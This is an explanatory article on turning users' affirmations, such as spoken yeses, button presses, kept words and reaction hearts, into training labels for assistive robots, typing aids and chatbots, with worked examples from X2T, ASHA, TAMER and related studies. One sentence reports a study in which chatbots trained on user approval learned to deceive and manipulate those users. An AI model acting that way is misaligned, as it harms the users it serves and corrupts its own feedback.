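# User affirmation as a training signal for deployed assistive robots and machines

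## How a user's affirmation becomes a training label

Assistive robots, typing aids and software assistants usually finish a task in front of the person who asked for it, and that person often reacts with a nod, a "yes", a button press or a typed "thanks". An affirmation is any such signal that the machine did what the user wanted. Developers can store affirmations as labels and retrain the machine on them. The labels come from ordinary use and cost the developer very little, but the people who give them are trying to get something done and have no particular reason to think about training data.

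Suppose a woman with little use of her arms asks a robot arm to put a medicine cup within her reach. The arm picks up the cup, carries it across the bedside table, sets it down, and asks, "Is that right?" She says "yes". Her answer has to go through several steps before it can change how the arm moves in the future, and a developer has to make a choice at nearly every step.

### From the word to the update

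An episode runs from her request to the end of the arm's movement. During it, the arm chooses its actions using its policy, a trained rule that takes in observations (camera images, joint positions, the words of the request) and outputs movements. A useful log records the observations and movements at each step, along with which policy was running. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes this kind of record-keeping for 96 robots that trained one shared policy. Each request for the next few movements includes the identity of the robot, the episode and the step, and the response includes the version of the policy that computed it. A single episode of packing a phone takes up 1.58 gigabytes. The data stays at the robot's site until a person labels the episode a success or a failure, and is then sent to the training servers. Those labels came from operators, who also reset the scene,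 rather than from users, but a user's label would go in the same field of the record.

Software then has to turn the sound of her voice into a 1 or a 0. Speech recognition and programs that read nods both make mistakes, but even a correct 1 still has to be linked to what the robot did. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso with arms that take 50 commands a second. At that rate, a twenty-second reach for the cup contains a thousand actions, and the yes covers all of them, including those that knocked the gripper into the lamp. Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation*, count this among the main obstacles to learning from deployed robots, because with one outcome per episode and patchy coverage of situations, an algorithm cannot reliably tell which actions caused the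 result.

A failure label has the same problem because it doesn't show when things went wrong. The fleet system therefore examines up to three seconds of a failed episode but leaves out the last third of a second, because the robot may already have failed by then and the label may have come late. Short episodes ease the problem. In *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2019), a robot tries to pick up a bite of unfamiliar food. Each attempt uses one strategy and yields one success or failure, so there is little credit or blame to divide among separate actions. The robot still learns nothing about how the other strategies would have done.

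The label next becomes a reward, the number that training is meant to maximise. The simplest conversion gives 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) used it in *ASHA*, where people steered a simulated robot arm by eye gaze and pressed a button at the end of each episode to report success or failure. Amin and colleagues chose a conversion that also favours speed. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 0 if the episode succeeded and a large negative constant if it failed. They then trained a second model, the value function, to predict from any moment of an episode how much reward is still to come. For a successful episode, this is minus the number of steps left.

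The value function spreads one label over a thousand actions. Suppose it predicts 600 steps to go and, one second (50 steps) later, 500. The arm has taken 50 steps and come 100 steps closer to finishing, so those actions score +50. If the cup had slipped and the prediction had risen to 700, they would have scored −150. These scores depend on the quality of the labels. If users often said yes to a cup set down too far away, the value function would learn to predict zero steps left for a cup in that position.

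The developer can then use the rewards to update the policy. The two simplest methods are filtering, which imitates only the affirmed episodes, and weighting, which imitates every episode with a weight w that depends on its reward. If log π(τ) is the log-probability that the policy gives to the actions of episode τ, filtering raises the sum of log π(τ) over the episodes with a yes, and weighting raises the sum of w · log π(τ) over all episodes. These sums are the same if w is the reward and the reward is 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise. They differ when the reward takes more values, or when the developer subtracts the average reward. If 80 percent of episodes get a yes, subtraction gives those episodes a weight of 0.2 and the rest a weight of −0.8, so training now pushes the policy away from the actions it took in episodes without a yes.

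*Learning from Fleet Experience* shows why filtering, despite its simplicity, counts as reinforcement learning. The gradient of the success probability J (the direction in which small changes to the policy raise J fastest) equals the average of y · ∇log π(τ), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Imitating only the successes follows the average of ∇log π(τ) over episodes with y = 1, which is the same quantity divided by J. So a small step of imitation, on episodes that the current policy itself produced, moves the policy in the direction that raises J fastest. The same algebra holds if y records whether the user said yes, in which case the step moves the policy towards a higher probability of hearing yes.

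Both methods waste information. Ren and colleagues point out that successful episodes largely repeat what the policy already does well. Discarding the failures also removes the evidence of what to avoid. Amin and colleagues object that weighting, in practice, discards or heavily discounts much of the data. They train on all of it and add an input that indicates whether each action scored well or badly. The fleet system searches successful episodes for the stretches that most resemble the moments before a failure, then trains on those stretches more often. On the phone-packing task, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent.

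Chen and colleagues use another method to learn more from failures. They observe that a standard algorithm with 1-and-0 rewards "essentially imitates" the successes and would need an impractical amount of a user's time. Their system assumes that a user whose attempt fails will try the same task again until it works. When the user presses the success button, the system infers the goal from the final state and relabels the earlier failures with the actions that would have reached it. In tests with simulated users on a light-switch task, success averaged 83 percent with this relabelling and 54 percent without it, while a standard algorithm starting from scratch never succeeded. With relabelling, however, one false affirmation (a yes for a task the machine did not do as wanted) would mislabel the whole run of attempts before it, a risk that the tests with simulated users could not reveal.

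Some developers put a reward model between the user and the policy, where it predicts the feedback the user would give and stands in for the user. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes one for an interface that lets people type by looking at words on a screen. The model uses the webcam image and the chosen word to estimate the probability that the user will keep the word rather than delete it. The interface multiplies this by the probability that the original gaze tracker gave the word, and picks each word with probability proportional to the product. In a hypothetical case, the tracker gives "later" a probability of 0.5 and "water" 0.3, and the reward model estimates that the user would keep them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.10 and 0.27, so "water" becomes the more likely choice.

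Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of tuning chatbots, also uses a reward model. This model is fitted mainly to the judgments of paid raters who follow written guidelines. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly.

Last, the developer ships the new policy, so the arm that next asks the woman with the medicine cup will be running a policy that her yes helped to train. X2T updates its reward model after every input. Amin and colleagues instead gather a batch of episodes and retrain from their original pre-trained model to avoid drift. They found that a single round often brought a large improvement. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, turns user interactions into rewards and produces a new version of its model about every five hours. For its Tab suggestions, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect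 the data for the next training step. It works this quickly because its gradient estimate is correct only for suggestions that the current policy made, so each new version needs new user reactions.

### What a yes costs the user

A button press is quick and fairly hard to misread, but the user must be able to make the movement reliably once per episode. A spoken yes leaves the hands free but usually needs a question first. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), on robots that learn a person's preferences, derives a rule for stopping once the expected value of another answer no longer outweighs the burden of the question, such as the time it takes the person. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the robot selects only a tiny fraction of the states it passes through in training, shows them to the user, and asks whether each counts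 as success.

In *PACT* (2026), a household-assistance agent can ask its user a question before acting, but each question carries a penalty c. The agent scores 1 for rightly going ahead without asking, 1 − c for asking a question it needed, −c for asking one it did not need, and −1 for wrongly going ahead. If P is the probability that it needs to ask, asking scores P − c on average and going ahead scores 1 − 2P, so asking is better only when P is above (1 + c)/3. A similar calculation for "Is that right?" would stop the arm from asking once it succeeds most of the time. This would spare the user questions, but it would also cut off the supply of labels.

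Gestures take even less effort from the user, because people make them anyway. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reports smiles and nods after correct behaviour, and frowns and averted eyes after mistakes. It also reports that people differed greatly in how expressive they were, and that some reactions did not fit what had happened. Typing "thanks" takes a second on a keyboard, but much longer for someone who types by gaze.

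Reaction emojis are among the sparser forms of affirmation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart that a user can add to a message by pressing and holding it, then selecting the symbol. About 0.1 percent of messages get a heart. They label every other message in their data 0, so good answers to people who never use hearts get the same label as bad answers.

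A system can also infer approval when the user does nothing. X2T treats a word as correct unless the user deletes it, so labeling takes no extra effort. This works only if users tend to delete wrong words and leave right ones alone. Developers chose to label inaction as 1 in Gao and colleagues' data and as 0 in Han and colleagues' data.

### What a yes can mean

The woman's yes may mean that the cup is within her reach, that she is satisfied, or that she wants the robot to stop asking. She could be satisfied with a cup placed slightly too far away if her sister is there to pass it, or dissatisfied with a well-placed cup if the arm swung past her face. The log stores a 1 for every yes, whatever she meant. Chen and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by defining the button as a report of task success or failure. A heart in a chat window has no such definition, and Han and colleagues noticed that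 people often used hearts to end a conversation warmly, so their reward model partly learned to predict when users were saying goodbye.

Two probabilities describe how closely a user's yes matches whether the machine did the task. The yes-rate after success, a, is the probability of a yes when the machine did the task, and the yes-rate after failure, b, is the probability of a yes when it did not. For the medicine cup, let a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, values invented for this example. The user then withholds a yes after one success in twenty, perhaps because the arm was slow or came too close, and says yes after three failures in ten, because she is tired or polite or can manage anyway.

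Suppose also that she always answers. If the arm succeeds in 800 of 1,000 episodes, she says yes to 760 of the successes and 60 of the failures. In general, if the arm's success rate is p, she says yes at the rate ap + b(1 − p), which is 0.82 here. A developer who trains the arm to imitate only the affirmed episodes will therefore use 820, of which 60, about 7 percent, end with the cup out of reach. If the arm succeeded only half the time and her habits stayed the same, she would affirm 475 successes and 150 failures, so 24 percent of the training episodes would be failures.

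### Feedback that changes only the task at hand

A machine can also use feedback immediately and then discard it. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers in a mock restaurant a tablet with one button, which signals to the waiter robot only that something failed. A language model receives the press in a prompt, along with the customer's order and a list of the robot's actions so far. It infers what went wrong and makes a new plan, such as putting back the wrong drink and looking for the right one. The robot uses the press to correct the current order, not as a label for training the next version of its policy.

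The robot completed 21 of 38 orders (55 percent) without the button and 43 of 50 with it. This comparison somewhat overstates the button's benefit, because different people took part in the two conditions and only eight of the 43 successes were recoveries after a press. Without those eight, the robot would still have completed 35 of 50 orders (70 percent) in the button condition, and error correction does not explain the gap between 55 and 70 percent.

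The failures are more informative for anyone who wants training labels. Users pressed the button eight times and the robot recovered eight times, so users apparently didn't press it for any of the seven orders that stayed wrong. Terashima and colleagues report that some users did not notice the robot's mistake, and that some, especially schoolchildren, tended not to press the button even when the robot failed. If the designers had stored each unpressed button as a yes, they would have collected 42 affirmations, seven of them false, even though these users were watching the robot closely at an event. A missed failure leads to only one wrong drink when the button is used on the spot, but in a training set it would count in favour of serving that drink again.

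### Three views of the label

People who work on these systems take three approaches to a user's yes. Some take her word for it, because a user who wanted a cup knows whether she can reach it. Others treat the yes as a message from a teacher, whose meaning depends on what she is trying to get the machine to do. Others check the result separately, using a paid rater who watches the video, a sensor under the cup, or a follow-up an hour later to see whether she took her medicine.

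Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, has worked both on systems that learn from user affirmation and on the risks of training on it. She co-authored ASHA and X2T, which learn from what their users report or do not delete. She also co-authored *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), in which chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned to deceive and manipulate those users to get their approval.

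## The case for taking the user's word

ASHA and X2T, the assistive systems that Dragan helped to build, accept users' reports without checking them. If the woman with the medicine cup says yes, training treats the task as a success. The main argument for this is that she knows things nobody else does. There may be two cups on the bedside table when she asks for "the cup". A rater who watches the video afterwards can see where the arm put one of them, but not which one she meant, or that she wanted it further left than usual because her right hand was stiff that morning.

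Even researchers who work closely with a user can fail to find out what he meant. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Surgeons implanted electrodes in a part of his brain that controls speech, and software turns the activity there into text as he tries to talk. The researchers tried to establish what he had meant in 1,189 sentences from his early conversations by asking him, reading the context and checking which speech sounds the software had found likely. They could confirm the intended words of 925 sentences but not of the other 264, or 22 percent. A judge who couldn't ask him would presumably have confirmed fewer.

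Users have more authority on some questions than on others. If a user says a robot arm came too close to her face for comfort, that settles it, because the standard is her comfort. But she can be wrong, like anyone else, about whether a cup holds the right dose. Taking her word on whether the robot did what she wanted requires only that other judges would be wrong about that more often than she would.

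User feedback also has practical advantages. It costs the developer little, and it comes from the person who will use the machine, in the wheelchair and room where they will use it. Because the user keeps giving feedback, the machine can adjust when their condition or surroundings change.

### A typing aid that learns from deletions

X2T is for people who cannot use a keyboard but can give a computer some other input, such as webcam images of their eyes. Such an interface normally needs a calibration session, in which the user looks at known points on the screen and the software learns which images go with which points. The software then stays the same while the user shifts in her chair and the light changes. It cannot collect new calibration data as she types because the new images are not labeled with the word she is looking at.

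Gao and colleagues use the backspace to supply the missing information, with r = 0 for a deleted word and r = 1 for any other. Every selection therefore produces a label, unlike the rare hearts in Meta's data. Write p(r = 1 | x, u) for the reward model's estimate that the user will keep word u given the input x, and d(u | x) for the probability that the original interface, which Gao and colleagues call the default, gives that word. X2T's rule for choosing a word is then:

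π(u | x) ∝ p(r = 1 | x, u) · d(u | x)

This is Bayes' theorem, which updates the default's probabilities on the condition that the user keeps the word. The sign ∝ means the products still have to be divided by their sum. Suppose the earlier choice between "later" and "water" also includes "walker". The default gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model predicts that the user would keep them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The products are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.10, which add up to 0.47, so the final probabilities are about 0.21, 0.57 and 0.21. An interface that samples from these would type "water" only about 57 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues found that sampling could hurt performance in their gaze study, so their interface always chose the most probable word.

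In that study, the screen showed eight words in a circle, only one of them correct. The reward model estimated a point on the screen from the webcam image and gave each word a probability that decreased with its distance from that point. A kept word therefore indicated where the user had been looking, as a calibration session would have. A deleted word was less informative because it ruled out only one word and left seven possible.

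Twelve people each made 250 selections with X2T and 250 with the default, and half of them used X2T first. Each condition took roughly 17 minutes, at about four seconds per selection. Even in that time the default became less accurate, possibly because people moved their heads or the lighting changed. X2T stayed near its starting accuracy, so its improvement over the default came largely from preventing this decline. It did better than the default for 10 of the 12 participants and helped least where the default already worked well.

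Participants deleted wrong words and kept right ones in 98.6 percent of selections. To see how much X2T depended on this accuracy, Gao and colleagues replayed the data with some of the labels flipped at random. X2T beat the default over a wide range of error rates and fell behind only when half the labels were flipped, which left them uninformative. Random flips narrow the difference between good and bad words, but they do not make a bad word look better than a good one.

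The users also learned. When Gao and colleagues ran X2T on images people had produced while using the default, it did worse than on images produced while using X2T. People had evidently changed how they looked at the screen to suit the system. A model that a developer trains in advance on other people's data would miss this kind of adjustment.

Two further experiments tested other inputs. In the first, Gao and colleagues used handwriting samples from 60 people and a default trained on a different collection of handwriting. X2T again did significantly better than the default. A version trained on one writer recognised 99.5 percent of that writer's characters but only 1.7 to 3.3 percent of those of three other people, about as well as guessing among the 27 possible characters. This is excellent for a device with one owner but a problem if several residents of a care home share it.

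The other experiment involved one person with a brain implant, who chose among four buttons. The default, trained on older recordings, got 46.3 percent of selections right, and X2T got 60.7 percent. The default never selected the top button, so every attempt to choose it failed, while 70.2 percent of those attempts succeeded with X2T.

In both of these experiments, however, the researchers knew the right answer each time, so they had software press backspace after every wrong choice. The results therefore show what X2T can do with perfect labels. Only in the gaze study did people supply the labels, and those people had an average age of 21 and were typing sentences the researchers had given them. The researchers needed known sentences to measure accuracy, but the argument for taking the user's word depends on situations where only the user knows what she wants to type, and the study did not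 include those.

How long a calibration lasts also depends on the input. A webcam calibration deteriorated within minutes, but an implant's can last much longer. Card and colleagues found in offline analyses that their speech decoder stayed accurate for at least 20 days without new training data. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023) reports that a person with ALS used an implant for three months without recalibration. The case for constant feedback is therefore weaker for such devices, at least as a way of keeping them working.

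### A robot arm that infers the goal

A robotic arm is harder to train from a user's affirmation than a typing aid, because the arm has to learn both what the user wants and how to do it. In ASHA, Chen and colleagues separate the two by first training the arm to do a range of tasks without a user. The user's feedback then only has to teach the arm what her eye movements mean.

In this first stage, pre-training, a simulated arm practises pressing each of five light switches or reaching for each of two bottles on a shelf, using a reward that the developers wrote. One network compresses the target's position into a code of three numbers. A second network, the policy, takes the code and the arm's current state and outputs forces for the arm's seven joints. A training penalty discourages irrelevant detail in the code, so that the user's gaze will not have to convey it later.

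When the user arrives, ASHA replaces the first network with one that produces the code from her gaze. The pre-trained policy still controls the joints. Suppose she wants the third switch. The arm presses the fourth switch on one attempt, runs out of time on the next, and then presses the third switch. The log records two failures followed by a success.

ASHA treats the position of the switch that the arm has just pressed as her goal. It then computes what the pre-trained policy would have done with that goal at every step of the successful episode, and trains the gaze network to produce those actions. This is better than copying what the arm actually did, because a successful episode may include detours. ASHA also reuses the two earlier failures by relabelling them with the same goal, which is called hindsight relabelling, so her one yes provides a suitable action for every step of three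 episodes.

Chen and colleagues tested ASHA with 12 people. They first calibrated the gaze network by recording participants' eyes as they watched short videos of the arm performing tasks. In one condition the network then stayed fixed, and in the other it kept learning from the button for 50 episodes, or about 11 minutes. The researchers also ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. These used simulated input, the target's position plus random noise, over 100 episodes.

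| Average success rate | Switch, 12 people | Switch, simulated input | Bottle, 12 people | Bottle, simulated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm ignores the user | 20% | 19% | 49% | 44% |
| Calibrated once, then fixed | 41% | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| ASHA | 52% | 83% | 74% | 79% |
| ASHA without relabelling failures | not tested | 54% | not tested | 55% |

With real people, learning from the button raised success by 11 percentage points on the switch task and 9 on the bottle task. With simulated input, the gains were 33 and 26 points. The simulated runs had twice as many episodes to learn from, and their input always indicated the target in the same way, but people changed their approach. One participant exaggerated their eye movements when the arm went wrong, and another tried looking at different corners of the screen. All the evidence for relabelling failures comes from simulated input.

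ASHA could also learn tasks that were missing from the calibration. When Chen and colleagues left one of three switches out of the videos, ASHA's success rate rose as people used it, although it averaged only 43 percent over the session. A user would need this ability after moving into a new flat with a switch that nobody planned for.

The participants' button presses matched the simulator's record in 98 percent of episodes, but the judgement was easy. The simulator marked the target in blue, ended the episode as soon as the arm pressed any switch, and automatically recorded a failure if time ran out. A person at home would have to decide for herself whether the cup was close enough, with no simulator record to check her answer against.

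### When the user's word is wrong

People can have good reasons to leave a wrong word in place, and X2T then records a success. If the interface types "glass" instead of "cup", a carer will still bring a drink. To correct the word, the user has to delete it and try again, and the next attempt may also fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, correction takes 1/s further attempts on average, which is 1.25 when s is 0.8 and 2.5 when s is 0.4. A user who weighs up the trouble will put up with more errors from a bad interface than from a good one, so the labels would be least reliable when the interface is least accurate and most needs training.

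Gao and colleagues did not test what happens when users accept near misses. Their participants had set sentences to type and little reason to accept them. The test with randomly flipped labels does not cover this case either, because the errors users tolerate are not random. If a user who wants "cup" usually accepts "glass", that mistake is repeatedly mislabeled as 1, and the reward model learns that looking at "cup" means "glass".

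A false affirmation can do more damage in ASHA. Chen and colleagues did not study this case, but the consequence follows from their algorithm. Suppose the user wants the third switch and four attempts fail. On the fifth attempt, the arm presses the fourth switch, and the user presses the success button because she is tired. ASHA then takes the fourth switch as the goal of all five attempts and trains the gaze network to interpret her looking at the third switch as a request for the fourth.

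A false report of success can mislabel at most five episodes, because the study moved people on to a new task after five failed attempts. When all five failed, ASHA learned nothing from them, since it had no success from which to infer the goal. So the system would have lost some data if the user had honestly reported a fifth failure, but the false report gives it five episodes of wrong data. ASHA also keeps all its past data, so these episodes would remain in every later round of training, although correct ones would gradually outnumber them.

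Wrongly reporting a failure is much less serious than wrongly reporting a success. If the user presses "failure" after the arm has pressed the right switch, ASHA waits for a later success. If she then tries the same switch again and reports success, relabelling gives the earlier episode its correct goal. Designers who use this method should therefore tell people to press the success button only when they are sure.

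### Disabled users since then

X2T and ASHA are several years old, and their main studies did not involve disabled people at home. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer and more recent test, in which the man with the speech implant used his system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. After each sentence, he can correct the text and then rates it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. The researchers told him to be strict, so that "cat" for "cats" would not count as correct. Sentences from his daily life that he confirms as correct become training data for later versions of the decoder.

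The user produced 183,060 sentences. He rated 53.3 percent of them as decoded correctly the first time and corrected another 12.9 percent. He therefore supplied approved text for about 121,000 sentences while talking to his family and working full time. Paid raters could not have done this, because they would not have known what he was trying to say.

His yes is also unusually informative. When he confirms a twenty-word sentence, the software learns every speech sound he was attempting, in order, and can check its predictions against each one. The robot arm doesn't learn from the woman's yes which movements it should have made, so ASHA has to construct a list of them from its pre-training.

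The study did not include a decoder that learned nothing from daily use, so it cannot show how much this learning helped, but a bug fix provides a clue. According to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), the researchers fixed a major bug in the code that recalibrates the speech decoder in the background on day 412 after the operation. Accuracy in everyday use improved immediately. The newest speech decoder needs at most 20 practice sentences at the start of a day. The cursor the participant controls with the same implant, for which he gives no ratings, still takes about nine minutes of calibration a day. He explains in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that he needed both speech and cursor control because he could not work independently without a mouse.

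The supplement also includes his account of how he rates sentences. He calls a sentence mostly correct if at least two thirds of it is right. Three or four times a week he turns the ratings off, for instance when his chair is too far from the eye tracker or he needs to speak quickly in an emergency, but he thinks this affects less than 1 percent of his sentences. He began checking every sentence with a single mistake, to see if he could fix it, after the researchers told him how important this was. The option "one word wrong" exists because he asked for it.

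Few developers will have a user who, like this one, knows the people who train the system and what they do with his ratings. Even so, the sentences he approves are not a fair sample of what he tries to say. He usually does not try to repair a completely garbled sentence, so the decoder gets no correct text for its worst failures. He suspects that most of these failures are very short attempts to get one exact word across. Stricter and more honest ratings of the same kind would not fill this gap.

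Researchers working on physical robots have moved towards asking users for more than a yes. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people speak to a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, as it carries out tasks such as scratching their forearm. The robot pauses while a language model converts the remark into a change of position, speed or force. A remark like "further up" gives the direction of the correction, while a "no" would show only that something was wrong. Only the user can locate an itch, but here too the researchers chose the goal and marked it with stickers on the participant's arm.

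In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues plan to have nurses, therapists, relatives and other carers teach a pair of robot arms by guiding them through movements. The carers will make up to three visits to a house that serves as a laboratory, and on the last visit they will choose their own tasks. Although the carers will teach by demonstration, the researchers will also compare how well people think the robot performs with how well it does on a fixed scoring scheme. A large difference would be a warning against relying on the same people's affirmations to train the robot.

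In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), Shankar, Ding and Gao let people with paralysis describe their preferences in their own words. Ten adults watched videos of a Stretch 3 robot fetching things in a kitchen, then said how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how much distance it should keep. Each participant did this by filling in a questionnaire, by choosing between pairs of robot settings, and by commenting freely in speech or text.

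Asking people to choose between pairs is a common way to teach a robot their preferences, but it worked badly in Shankar and colleagues' study. A full set required 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent exhaustion, and at that pace the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Free comments averaged 6 minutes and 16 seconds, and participants rated them as less demanding than the comparisons on every scale. The questionnaire took only 4 minutes and 10 seconds, but participants found it more mentally and physically demanding than commenting. The study did not test a simple yes after each task, so its results count against comparisons as a source of labels but do not show how tiring a yes would be.

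To turn the comments into rules for the robot, a language model first sorted them using a framework from occupational therapy. It then wrote a default for each setting, along with exceptions and the reasons for them. One exception was a larger distance when the robot approaches from the side, because the user had felt unsafe there. The system then turned these into decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions that lead to a setting. It ran this process ten times, and a second language model selected the version with the fewest structural faults. Two experts checked 42 of the model's conclusions about users' preferences and found that the trees represented all of them correctly.

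Participants generally agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the settings safe. But participants assessed the rules made from their own comments without seeing a robot follow them. In the videos, the researchers had controlled the arm remotely. Unlike X2T and ASHA, the system also does not learn from further use. All ten participants could speak or type, but people who can do neither may have only a button.

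The therapists marked the system down for lacking clinical foresight, because it did not use a person's diagnosis to adjust settings before the person had said anything.

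## The case for reading feedback as a message from a teacher

X2T and ASHA treat a yes as a report on what the machine has just done, but people also use praise to encourage and guide a learner. A parent says "good" when a child's hand moves towards the right puzzle piece, "well done" for a poor first attempt, and nothing once the child finds the puzzle easy. If the woman with the medicine cup teaches the robot arm this way, her yes may mean "keep trying" in the first week and "that's the right place" in the third. By the tenth week she may say nothing because the arm always gets it right. If a log stores these three weeks as 1, 1 and 0, the arm's best week scores lower than its worst.

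Several research groups have therefore started from what a person is trying to achieve by giving feedback, and designed learning methods to match.

### How people taught a simulated robot

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. Participants could not control Sophie or give instructions. They could only send positive or negative messages, on a scale from −1 to 1, by dragging the mouse up or down. If they clicked on an object first, the message was meant to be about that object. The instructions described all messages as feedback. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards.

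Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. The method assumes that a reward concerns what has just happened, but many participants used rewards to influence what would happen next. For example, when Sophie was facing the shelf, some gave a positive message about the empty bowl still on it. Since an empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement to reward, Thomaz and colleagues counted these messages as guidance, meaning roughly "pick that up". Fifteen of the 18 participants sent such messages about the bowl or the baking tray. For eight participants, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used.

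The algorithm ignored which object a participant had clicked on and credited the reward to Sophie's latest action. If she had just put down a spoon she still needed, a click meant as "now the bowl" would have taught her to put down the spoon.

On average, 69.8 percent of the messages were positive. Most participants already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that she earned more praise as she improved. Some participants said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have given up on negative messages because Sophie did not visibly react to them. The study could not separate these two explanations.

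Participants also gave feedback more often as training went on, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They averaged 0.77 messages per action over the session, and by the third quarter many were sending about one per action. Several said they gave more once they realised the feedback was working.

If users of a real robot behave like this, each user's yes-rate after failure would be high at the start, when the robot fails often and seems to need encouragement, and lower later. Politeness could also raise the rate, but a user who says yes to encourage the robot would stop once it improved.

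One remedy is to give people a separate way to say what they were trying to say with the reward. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to accept guidance about what to do next, and in a second user study, Sophie learned significantly better on several measures. The robot arm might have one button for "go on" and another for "that's right".

In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz and colleagues present this research as a study of how people would train assistive robots. But their participants had come to teach, and their pay depended on how well Sophie learned. A woman who has asked the arm for her medicine is neither there to teach it nor paid according to how well it learns, although she may still encourage it out of habit.

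### Which action the praise was for

Encouragement causes a problem for methods that add up future rewards. Sophie's algorithm discounted each later step by a factor of 0.75, so a reward one step away counted for 75 percent of its value and a reward two steps away for 56 percent. Suppose an encouraging teacher gives 0.7 for every reasonable-looking step and 1 for finishing, which ends the episode. The best policy is then never to finish the cake, because taking reasonable-looking steps forever is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.75) = 2.8, while finishing now is worth only 1.

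Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid this by ignoring future praise altogether. Their method, TAMER, fits a reward model Ĥ(s, a) to the person's feedback on action a in situation s, and then chooses the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

A University of Texas at Austin page on the project describes this as a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone justify it by pointing out that a person watching an action has already thought about where it leads. If she says "good" as the gripper turns towards the cup, she has taken into account that turning is the first step in fetching it. Her feedback already reflects the consequences she expects, so adding up later feedback would count them twice. The predictions do not have to be accurate, provided the best action is ranked highest.

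TAMER still has to work out which action she was reacting to. People take time to respond, and a robot may have done several other things by then. Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to one recent action, and they model the person's delay with a probability distribution. Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the person meant it, which is the area under the distribution for the time that action lasted. The distribution is zero for the first 0.2 seconds, because people cannot react faster than that.

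In one of their experiments, actions lasted about 0.15 seconds and the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the person presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds ago. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. Of that time, 0.10 seconds fall within the 0.40-second range of possible delays, so it gets 0.10/0.40 = 25 percent of the credit. The two actions before that get 37.5 percent each. TAMER then compares the key press with the feedback it would have predicted for this mixture of actions, and corrects the model in proportion to each action's share.

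Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and 19 trained it to drive a simulated car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The trainers knew nothing about the algorithm, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Their feedback made early learning much faster. By the third game of Tetris, TAMER was clearing about 66 lines per game, while a standard reinforcement learning method that Knox and Stone tried reached only about 30 after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could teach the program any more.

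A robot arm that takes 50 commands a second would issue 20 commands in a window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before each signal. Crediting 20 commands with each yes is much better than crediting a thousand, but it requires the user to watch the arm and comment as it moves. If she only answers "Is that right?" at the end, the same window would credit only commands issued when the arm was already still. TAMER suits a teacher who comments continuously, which most users of assistive machines will not want to do.

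### How much each yes should count

TAMER treats feedback as a quantity to predict. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues argue in *Policy Shaping* that there is no natural way to decide how large a reward "yes, that's right" should be, and that researchers have usually picked a number by trial and error. They instead treat each yes or no as a judgment about whether the action was the right one. The only number they need is the consistency C, the probability that a judgment is correct.

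Suppose an action has received y yes votes and n no votes. If it is right, the probability of getting those votes is C^y · (1 − C)^n, and if it is wrong, (1 − C)^y · C^n. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives the following, where D = y − n:

P(right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.8 and two more yes votes than no votes, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. Two yeses and no noes give the same result as six yeses and four noes. If C is 0.5, the votes are random and the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many there are.

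The method can combine these votes with what the machine has learned from its own experience by multiplying the two sets of probabilities, much as X2T multiplies the estimates of its reward model and its default interface.

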